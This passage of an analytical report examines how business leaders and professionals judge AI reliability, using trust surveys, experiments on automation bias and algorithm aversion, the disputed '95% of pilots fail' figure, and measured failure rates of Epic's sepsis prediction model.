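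| Workato and Amazon Web Services | 603 business and technology leaders (July 2025) | People who fully trust agents to run core business processes on their own | 6% |

### How one survey finds 84% and another 6%

Suppose an executive thinks an AI system is wrong 5% of the time. She could truthfully tell Workiva that she is "somewhat confident" in the system's output and still refuse to let it pay suppliers unsupervised. The same belief about the error rate would put her among Workiva's 84% and outside the 6%.

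The other answers in the 6% survey support this reading. According to Lichtenberg, another 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. Including the 6%, a total of 88% trusted agents with at least some work, which is close to Workiva's figure, so the headline number depends on how much trust the sponsor chooses to count.

Wording can also matter within one survey. SAS's *Study*, the announcement of a survey that the research firm IDC had carried out for SAS a year earlier, reported that 78% of organizations claimed to fully trust AI. But only 48% of respondents had "complete trust" in generative AI, 33% in agentic AI and 18% in traditional AI such as machine learning. The figures are compatible if many respondents completely trusted one kind of AI and not the others. It seems more likely that people express more trust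 in AI in general than in any particular kind. The 33% counts only complete trust, so comparing it with the 66% in the later SAS survey doesn't show that trust in agents doubled in a year.

Traditional AI ranked last for trust, which is odd because companies have used it longest and have had the most time to count its mistakes. Kathy Lange, a research director at IDC, suggested that humanlike interaction and familiarity encourage trust whether or not a system is accurate. This is an interpretation, since the survey didn't measure accuracy. If she is right, executives could trust a chatbot whose errors nobody has counted more than a statistical fraud model with ten years of recorded errors.

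Survey results also depend on who answers. Charter questioned only people who already use AI at work, which leaves out those who distrust it enough to avoid it. Yotzov and colleagues show that results can differ widely even on a factual question. McKinsey estimated that 88% of organizations used AI in 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of businesses did that December. They also warn that paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in some earlier research. They do not pay their own US and British respondents, and staff check the respondents' identities.

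Such checks are a reason to be careful with the more startling results. Futurism reported on a survey of 200 British business leaders by the market research agency 3Gem, in which 62% used AI to make most of their decisions and 46% relied on its advice more than on their colleagues'. *AI Is Changing More Than Work, It's Rewiring Executive Decision-Making* identifies the sponsor as the data company Confluent. In the Bank of England's much larger panel, a quarter of executives did not use AI at work that winter, and average use was 1.4 hours a week. It seems unlikely that most leaders could make most of their decisions with a tool they use so little. The 200 may have been unusually keen on AI, or some may have exaggerated.

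### What the sponsors sell

Many sponsors sell some precaution, so they want to show that companies are neglecting it as they rush ahead with AI. Workiva contrasted its 84% figure with the 26% of executives who said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. It called this a "disconnect", and its CFO recommended platforms that connect AI to auditable data, which Workiva sells.

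The two results don't necessarily conflict. An executive whose auditors found one error in 5,000 documents has good reason to be confident but would still count toward the 26%. The figure also depends on how thoroughly companies audit their AI output, since those that never do will never report an error.

One news report reversed the finding. Workiva had reported that errors got past the checks in a quarter of companies, but a day later *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) said that audits had detected the mistakes before they reached boards or outside audiences. The article copied the 26% correctly, so a reader who compared only the numbers would not notice the error.

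SAS has a similar interest. According to Geekzone's *AI market continues to mature in APAC, SAS report shows* (2026), in the company's 2026 report, organizations with "trustworthy AI" practices were 15 times more likely to report a strong return on their AI projects. This may be because companies that run projects well are better at both governance and making money. In the same announcement, SAS's chief technology officer said that the best agents can have error rates above 25% on complex tasks. This is one of the few failure rates in the coverage of these surveys, and it came from the sponsor. The finding that 66% of decision-makers trust agents doesn't show whether they expect agents to fail one time in four or one time in 100.

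Dataiku came closest to asking executives for a numerical estimate of AI reliability. In its survey, 38% of data executives were satisfied with less than 80% accuracy in decisions supported by AI, and 15% required 95% to 100%. These figures describe the accuracy executives would accept, and they may have expected higher or lower accuracy.

German executives were the least demanding, with 53% accepting less than 80%. They were also more likely to have abandoned an agent system they had bought because it performed poorly (56%, against 45% of all respondents). Heise reports that the researchers saw a link between the two. But the survey included only 103 Germans, so chance could move their figures by about ten percentage points either way. Companies may also have lowered their demands after being disappointed.

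The abandoned systems are still useful evidence, because nobody buys a system expecting to abandon it for poor performance. At 45% of these companies, at least one purchase turned out worse than somebody had hoped. But the survey coverage doesn't include the number of systems purchased, and dropping one system out of 20 would be a good record.

The fall from 75% to 56% in VentureBeat's surveys looks like a sudden loss of confidence. Among August respondents whose firms used agents, 32% said their firms already let agents make some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, and 24% said their firms were building toward it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. More of the August respondents had the final say on purchases, but the first figure fell further among them, from 88% to 61%. Plumb therefore sees a meaningful shift that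 the change in respondents cannot fully explain.

That would be a remarkable change for companies to make in a month, though. Different volunteers answered each time, and only about 118 of the 140 in August worked at firms with agents, so the two groups may have differed in ways that job titles don't capture. The August survey also gives a good reason for caution, since 61% of respondents whose firms test AI features before release had seen at least one feature pass its tests and then fail with customers in the past year. That figure covers 12 months, so it can't explain a change between July and August. A firm that released 200 features also counts the same as one that released two.

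### Whether senior people are more confident

Charter asked people of different ranks the same question, so its results are the best evidence here on seniority. Executives were twice as likely as individual contributors to trust AI over their own judgement. Managers were slightly more likely than executives to do so, at 34.8%, but with only 503 executives in the sample, that difference could easily be chance. Trust in AI therefore seems to rise when people start managing others and then level off.

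Among the explanations Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, gives in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) is that leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI is good at, while workers deal with specifics, where its gaps show. If so, both groups' trust in AI could be well calibrated. An insurer's chief executive and its claims handlers, for example, would be judging AI on different tasks with different failure rates. But the chief executive may misjudge a tool for handling claims if they rely on their experience with summaries.

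Elliott also pointed to pressure on leaders to have answers quickly. According to Charter, 81% of executives said they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers, yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubted. Elliott thought this was almost certainly because executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. An executive can therefore judge a system's errors accurately and still act as if they were rare.

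Trusting AI over one's own judgement can be reasonable. A manager who knows nothing about German tax law, for example, may be right to prefer a chatbot's answer to a guess. Calling the 32.8% overtrust would require knowing how often the executives and the AI were each right. Peck adds that Charter recorded what executives say about their trust but did not observe whether they follow AI's advice in important decisions, which is easier to study in an experiment.

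Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* reports that 68% of the data executives Dataiku surveyed said management overestimates AI's accuracy, and 73% said it underestimates how hard it is to make a system reliable before launch. Only 39% believed their leaders truly understood the technology. Data executives are closer to the test results than the chief executive is, so their opinion deserves some weight. But 60% of them feared for their jobs if AI did not produce measurable results within two years, which gave them a reason to describe their bosses' expectations as unrealistic.

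Comparing separate surveys makes the difference in trust between ranks look larger than Charter found. Batchelder cites research by the software company SAP in which 74% of executives trusted AI's business advice more than advice from colleagues or friends. In a survey covered by CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI*, 72% of workers said they would follow a coworker over an AI if the two disagreed. But the sponsors asked different questions, and a person with one excellent coworker and several mediocre ones could truthfully agree with both statements.

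### What people say in interviews

Interviews are better suited than surveys to finding out why someone trusts or refuses a system. Yu, Talwalkar and their colleagues interviewed 16 professionals and researchers about medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, who explained their reasons in some detail. None of them was a corporate executive choosing a product.

Several participants objected that AI systems can't explain their answers. One who spoke about criminal cases said that defense lawyers used to be able to cross-examine the probation officer or other expert who testified about the risk that someone would reoffend, but now they get a score. A public-sector participant said that a human's mistake usually has a reason, such as a failure to do due diligence, but an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain.

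These objections have little to do with how often the system fails. A risk score could be right more often than the probation officer and still be harder to defend in court. Business leaders in the 2026 SAS survey had the same concern. Semafor reports that their top reason for overriding an AI's decision was an inadequate explanation, which they cited more than twice as often as a wrong output. People who judge answers by their explanations will reject some correct ones and accept some wrong ones.

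KPMG (2026) asked 204 leaders of large US companies what leads them to override an AI output. Of these, 43% named low confidence or quality scores as a trigger, and 33% had no formal criteria. A confidence score is useful only if low-scoring outputs are wrong more often, which a company has to check on its own cases.

Interviewees were more positive about chatbots than about tools that give a single recommendation, because they could ask a chatbot follow-up questions. Doctors are used to discussing hard cases with each other, so a conversation feels more like a second opinion. But if a chatbot has misread a patient's record, its answer to a follow-up question may repeat the mistake.

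Attitudes also changed with what other people were doing. Participants from all four fields said that views of AI improved as people got used to it, especially when their organization supported it. One described clinicians becoming more interested after their hospital introduced a secure language model for all staff. This showed them that the hospital approved of the model, but not how often it made errors. In law, social pressure could also discourage use, and one participant said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

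The interviewers found many of their contacts through articles the contacts had written about AI, and only two of the 11 people they approached in law took part, so the participants may have had stronger opinions than their colleagues. In a similar study, interviewers could ask executives who sign AI contracts what failure rate they expected and where they got that number. Surveys seldom include questions about the source of a belief, although some hospital surveys include one about whether staff tested a tool locally.

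### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

In August 2025, many executives probably read that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by four people involved with NANDA, a project on AI agents with ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, traced how the figure came about and why it spread.

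The report covered custom AI tools built or bought for a particular business task. Of every 100 organizations, 60 had looked into such tools, 20 had run a pilot and five had successfully put one into use. The 95% failure rate counts every organization except those five, including 80 that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, a quarter succeeded. Wiblin blames journalists for the headline but points out that the report also described its results as a 95% failure rate.

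The report also set a high standard for success. A tool had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, but the report did not define "marked" or "sustained". A project that broke even counted as a failure, as did one on course to make money the following year. The 95% figure left out general tools such as ChatGPT, which staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used for work.

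The report drew on a small sample of 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Wiblin thinks the 5% came from the interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

A *Fortune* article brought the claim to a wide audience and gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. *Forbes*, Axios, *Harvard Business Review* and dozens of others repeated the claim, and Wiblin says it contributed to a fall in technology shares. Few of the people repeating it could have checked it, because the link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy and, according to Wiblin, the report was not publicly available when the story spread. Most people, including Wiblin, called the report "the MIT study", which made it sound like peer-reviewed academic research.

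The report's four authors were all working on AI agents, so they also had an interest in its conclusion. The report attributed the poor results to tools that do not learn or remember, recommended agent frameworks as the solution, and named NANDA as one of the best ways forward. Wiblin accepts that the authors probably believe in what they are building, but objects that the report did not disclose the conflict of interest.

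Wiblin goes too far in the other direction when he calls a 25% success rate impressive given how weak the AI models of 2024 were. The sample is too small to show whether pilots usually succeed or fail. If the 5% represents roughly three companies, the 25% is the same three out of about ten that ran pilots, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Neither percentage measures how often the AI made mistakes. In the report's survey, the main obstacle to moving from a pilot to full use was people's unwillingness to adopt new tools. A fraud tool that found every fraud would have counted as a failure if claims handlers refused to use it. An executive who took the 95% as a measure of reliability might have turned down a good product, or used the figure to justify a decision already made.

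Nobody seems to have measured how much the 95% figure changed executives' beliefs. The CFO Survey went out about three months after the *Fortune* article, and 42% of the CFOs whose firms had not invested in AI called it too immature. Some of them had probably seen the figure, but their answers don't show where they got the idea.

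## Experiments on overtrust, distrust and automation bias

Experimenters, unlike survey researchers, know how often the AI in their studies fails, because they set or measure the failure rate. They can therefore check whether people rely on the AI too much or too little.

### Choosing among good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles a purchase, a test of Akerlof's lemons theory on AI. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions, ten each on spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They found out immediately whether each answer was correct and earned a small bonus if it was.

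The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, or lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants had to work out the proportion. In three conditions, participants saw only the systems' names, and in another three they also saw each system's accuracy score. The score was an imperfect guide because a third of the lemons scored as high as the good systems. Each of these six conditions had 50 participants. Another 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw a score for data quality, which let them identify the one good system with certainty. After every decision, the researchers replaced the ten systems with a new set in the same proportions, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

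The researchers compared participants with a Bayesian buyer, who correctly updates the odds based on the evidence and picks the option with the better expected payoff. Suppose six of the ten systems are lemons, which are right 15% of the time, and the other four are good systems, which are right 90% of the time. All four good systems and two of the lemons have high scores. A high-scoring system picked at random will therefore be right 65% of the time (4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15%), compared with 45% for a system picked at random without the scores. Earlier studies suggested that participants would be right about 55% of the time by themselves, so the buyer should delegate to a high-scoring system if the scores are available, but not delegate otherwise.

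| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | What a Bayesian buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | Always delegates |
| Six | 45% | 65% | Delegates only with the scores |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | Never delegates |

Participants adjusted in the right direction but much too little. Across the conditions with and without accuracy scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine, whereas the Bayesian buyer goes from delegating everything to delegating nothing. Lee and See would call this poor resolution. As a result, participants used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad.

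Erlei and colleagues also asked participants how many of the ten systems they thought were lemons, which is similar to asking a buyer for a failure rate. People guessed too high when there were three lemons and too low when there were six or nine. Their guesses did not significantly improve over the 30 rounds, despite immediate feedback. Someone with no idea would probably guess about five, which would produce the same pattern, so the errors may reflect ignorance more than a general bias for or against AI.

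The accuracy scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three lemons (poor systems), participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten than those who did not. With six lemons, they got about 0.8 more right, and with nine there was no clear gain. An incomplete accuracy figure can therefore be useful if it is reported honestly. In this experiment, a low score always meant a lemon and sellers could not inflate scores, but buyers cannot count on either condition with a vendor's internal test.

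The 30 people who could identify the good system with certainty delegated only about 58% of their decisions to it. They got roughly five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. They also mention risk aversion, but that fits poorly, because a 90% chance of being right is both safer and better than a 55% chance. Participants' stated willingness to take risks also did not predict how much they delegated. Some may have found judging the reviews themselves more interesting than pressing the same button 30 times, but that motive would not apply to an insurer with 10,000 claims.

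The lemons in this experiment were also unusually bad. On a yes-or-no question, a system that is right 15% of the time is much worse than a coin toss, and anyone who knew this could do well by reversing its answers. Real products competing for the same customer are likely to be closer in quality, which makes the bad ones harder to recognize.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

In *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Half then discussed their forecasts in small groups, while the other half consulted ChatGPT and spoke to nobody. Everyone then gave a second forecast.

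Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer group's had improved. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, but this is a weak measure because an executive who copied a figure from the chatbot would also have copied its decimals.

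A bias in language models may well explain the optimism. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that models asked to forecast returns extrapolate recent trends, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic on average, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow. Nvidia's price had been climbing, so a chatbot with this bias would have pushed executives' forecasts upward.

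The finding about accuracy rests on one share over one month. If Nvidia had risen by $30, the optimists would have been more accurate, and because everyone forecast the same share, 300 executives provide little more evidence of accuracy than 30 would. The change in optimism is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the price did next. It may also matter for purchases, because many business buyers told Forrester that they use AI while buying. An executive who asks a chatbot how fast a fraud tool will pay for itself could receive a similarly optimistic projection, though nobody in this experiment had to assess a product.

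Writers on this subject often cite two older experiments led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Those who had a better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those who had a worse one. In a 2023 trial, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on business tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 made consultants faster and better at tasks within its abilities. But on a case the researchers designed to be beyond it, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

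Models have improved so much since 2023 that a current one might solve that case, and a consulting firm can no longer learn much about its own risk from the 19-point result. The recruiter result may hold up better, because as AI gets more accurate, people who check its work find fewer mistakes and have less reason to keep checking. Researchers who want a result that will outlast a particular model can plant the errors themselves, as several did in the medical experiments that followed.

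### When professionals receive wrong advice

Research on automation bias began with pilots. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in highly automated cockpits in the 1990s, and others later found it among doctors using clinical decision software. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed it in 2010 to limited attention. By their account, a claims handler with several urgent files is more likely to accept the software's recommendation than one with little to do.

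A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, shows how large automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
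|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong suggestion raised the error rate of inexperienced radiologists from about 20% to 80%, and that of the most experienced from about 18% to 55%. On these figures, a hospital that relies on senior staff to catch the software's mistakes would miss more than half of them. However, the researchers made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong, and radiologists who saw that many errors in practice would presumably stop trusting the product.

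Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in it had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations were sound, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

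Physicians given sound AI advice chose the correct main diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases without planted errors, it was right on only about 62% of the flawed ones. The trial had no group without AI, so a hospital cannot use it to judge whether doctors do worse with a flawed assistant than with none.

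Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did make that comparison, using the model's natural errors. They built an assistant that answers questions about skin conditions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and judged whether its citations supported it. They could then change their answer.

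The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. They switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the assistant was right, and kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time when the assistant was wrong. Most of the physicians therefore used some judgement about when to defer to the assistant.

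Citations strongly influenced that judgement. When the assistant was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23. The counts are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have concerned harder questions, on which physicians would be less sure anyway.

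Citations are still useful. The assistant was right on 93% of the questions where physicians agreed that at least one citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But wrong answers are most persuasive when they appear to have a source, so a vendor that presents citations as a safeguard against errors is leaving out a risk. Explanations can also fail to prevent errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not correct this.

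Other evidence makes automation bias look less alarming. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Twelve observations, 0.2% of the total, met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

The harm from automation bias depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it. In planted-error experiments, the AI's error rate is deliberately high.

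The second number may vary with the work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify. A handler can check in seconds whether the tool read an invoice total correctly, but might need a week to establish that a claim the tool passed was fraudulent.

### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model perform and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

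Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. But professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the algorithm fail, whereas people in the later experiments mostly judged algorithmic advice without seeing its past accuracy. A buyer could have both reactions during one purchase. Executives who have seen only a polished demonstration may expect too much, then lose faith after a few visible mistakes in the first week of use, even if the staff made more mistakes before.

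Medicine offers a case of neglected advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and let the rest use only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Distrust may be only part of the reason the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, since they may also have asked it worse questions than the researchers did.

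More recent results are better. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but physicians with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. Some of the remaining reluctance has little to do with accuracy. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' skepticism often came from being unable to see how a model had gathered the evidence for its diagnosis.

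### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran one of the few experiments that recorded what people expected from AI, what they later believed it had done and what it had actually done. It measured speed, not errors. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for it.

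The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed to complete tasks by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

Outside experts did worse. Economists who knew the study's design predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. A company that had asked either group would have formed a less accurate belief than one that had asked its own developers, and both companies would have wrongly expected a reduction.

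METR (2025) was much more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows developers down. The study had 16 developers, and AI could plausibly have increased the time they took by anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and they used models from early 2025.

The slowdown has probably not lasted. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One said he held back tasks that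 AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

This makes the belief harder to check as it spreads. If the people who expect the most from AI refuse to work without it, nobody can measure what they would have achieved otherwise. A company that has moved its whole claims department onto a new tool has the same problem, because no comparable group still works the old way.

For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer Claude model, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot shows how quickly a measured result can go out of date, but it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, because every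 participant had a model.

People's estimates of their own gains have grown as well. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. They reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier misjudgement, which may have made them more careful or led them to overcorrect. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

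Time is easier to observe than most kinds of error. The developers knew when they started and finished each task, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. An insurer has no such record of the frauds a tool has missed, so its impression of how many there were is unlikely to be more accurate.

### From users to buyers

Most participants in these experiments judged one recommendation at a time, but an executive who approves a purchase has to judge thousands of future recommendations without seeing any. The executive is therefore less exposed to a persuasive citation in a particular case, but also cannot notice when the citation is irrelevant.

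The executive must also predict how staff will respond to the tool. Suppose an insurer's handlers, working alone, judge 800 of 1,000 claims correctly, and the tool's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose also that the handlers accept and resist its advice at the same rates as the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

| | Tool right on 90% of claims | Tool right on 70% of claims |
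|---|---|---|
| Handlers wrong, tool right | 180 | 140 |
| Mistakes corrected (64.3%) | 116 | 90 |
| Handlers right, tool wrong | 80 | 240 |
| Right answers abandoned (35.4%) | 28 | 85 |
| Correct decisions in the end | 888 | 805 |

With the better tool, the handlers make 88 more correct decisions than before, but slightly fewer than the tool would make alone. With the worse tool, they make only five more. An executive who believed a vendor's figure of 90% when the true figure was 70% would lose nearly all of the benefit, even with a person checking every claim. Claims handlers may defer to the tool more or less than dermatologists do, and a company can find out only by watching them.

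These experiments offer little evidence about committees, which make most large purchases. The executives who discussed Nvidia with their peers became more cautious and more accurate, which suggests that discussion can restrain enthusiasm. But they had no vendor in the room and no superior who had already announced an AI strategy. They also made private forecasts first, so each brought an independent opinion. If the most senior person in a buying group speaks first, the others may defer, as firms do in an informational cascade.

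Purchases also take months, but the experiments give only modest support for the idea that this much time corrects mistaken beliefs. Participants in the lemons experiment learned little from 30 rounds of immediate feedback, and the developers in METR's study still misjudged AI's effect after using it on real tasks for weeks or months. However, a company can hire a statistician or ask another customer for its test results, which no participant could do. A 25-minute experiment cannot show whether executives use those months to gather evidence or to build support for a choice they have already made.

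Executives also face different incentives from participants in the lemons experiment, who lost their own bonus when they chose badly. If an executive buys a poor fraud tool, much of the harm falls on the handlers who work through its false alarms and the honest customers it flags. The loss from turning down a good tool goes almost unnoticed, since nobody counts the frauds it would have caught.

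## Failure rates of deployed systems against what buyers were told

An executive choosing an AI product can seldom look up how often it fails elsewhere. For a few widely used systems, though, researchers or auditors have counted failures after deployment, and anyone can compare their counts with the vendor's figures. It is harder to find out what the buyers believed, and they may not have believed a vendor's false claim.

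### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors can easily miss the early signs. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

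In its documents for customers, Epic reported that the model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals used the model, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.63. The researchers also counted the results when the model raised an alert for any score of 6 or more. The abstract gives the main counts, and the others can be calculated by subtraction.

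| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An executive who read "0.76" as "76% of alerts are right" would have overestimated the share of correct alerts by a factor of six, mostly by misreading the measure.

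Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. An alert might have led to earlier treatment for the other 183, or one in every 38 of all the patients flagged, with or without sepsis. The trade publication Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who rechecked patients every time the score passed 6 would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

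Epic disputed the conclusions, saying that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. But with a higher threshold, the system would have missed even more than 67% of cases, and Michigan's choice can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Hospitals often retrain staff when they introduce an alarm, so the model may not have caused the reduction.

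A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can score well by recognizing patients doctors already suspect have sepsis.

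As at Michigan, the model fell short of Epic's range at nine other hospitals, where a later study found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at the hospitals that arguably needed it most, those where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

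### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the main changes were that Epic adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis and that each hospital trains the model on its own patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

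| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time Epic's claim held up. Performance was just below the stated range at Michigan, within it at Oregon, and above it at the other two sites. The new version also beat the old one at all four, although the old one scored 0.84 at one of them, slightly better than Epic had promised for it.

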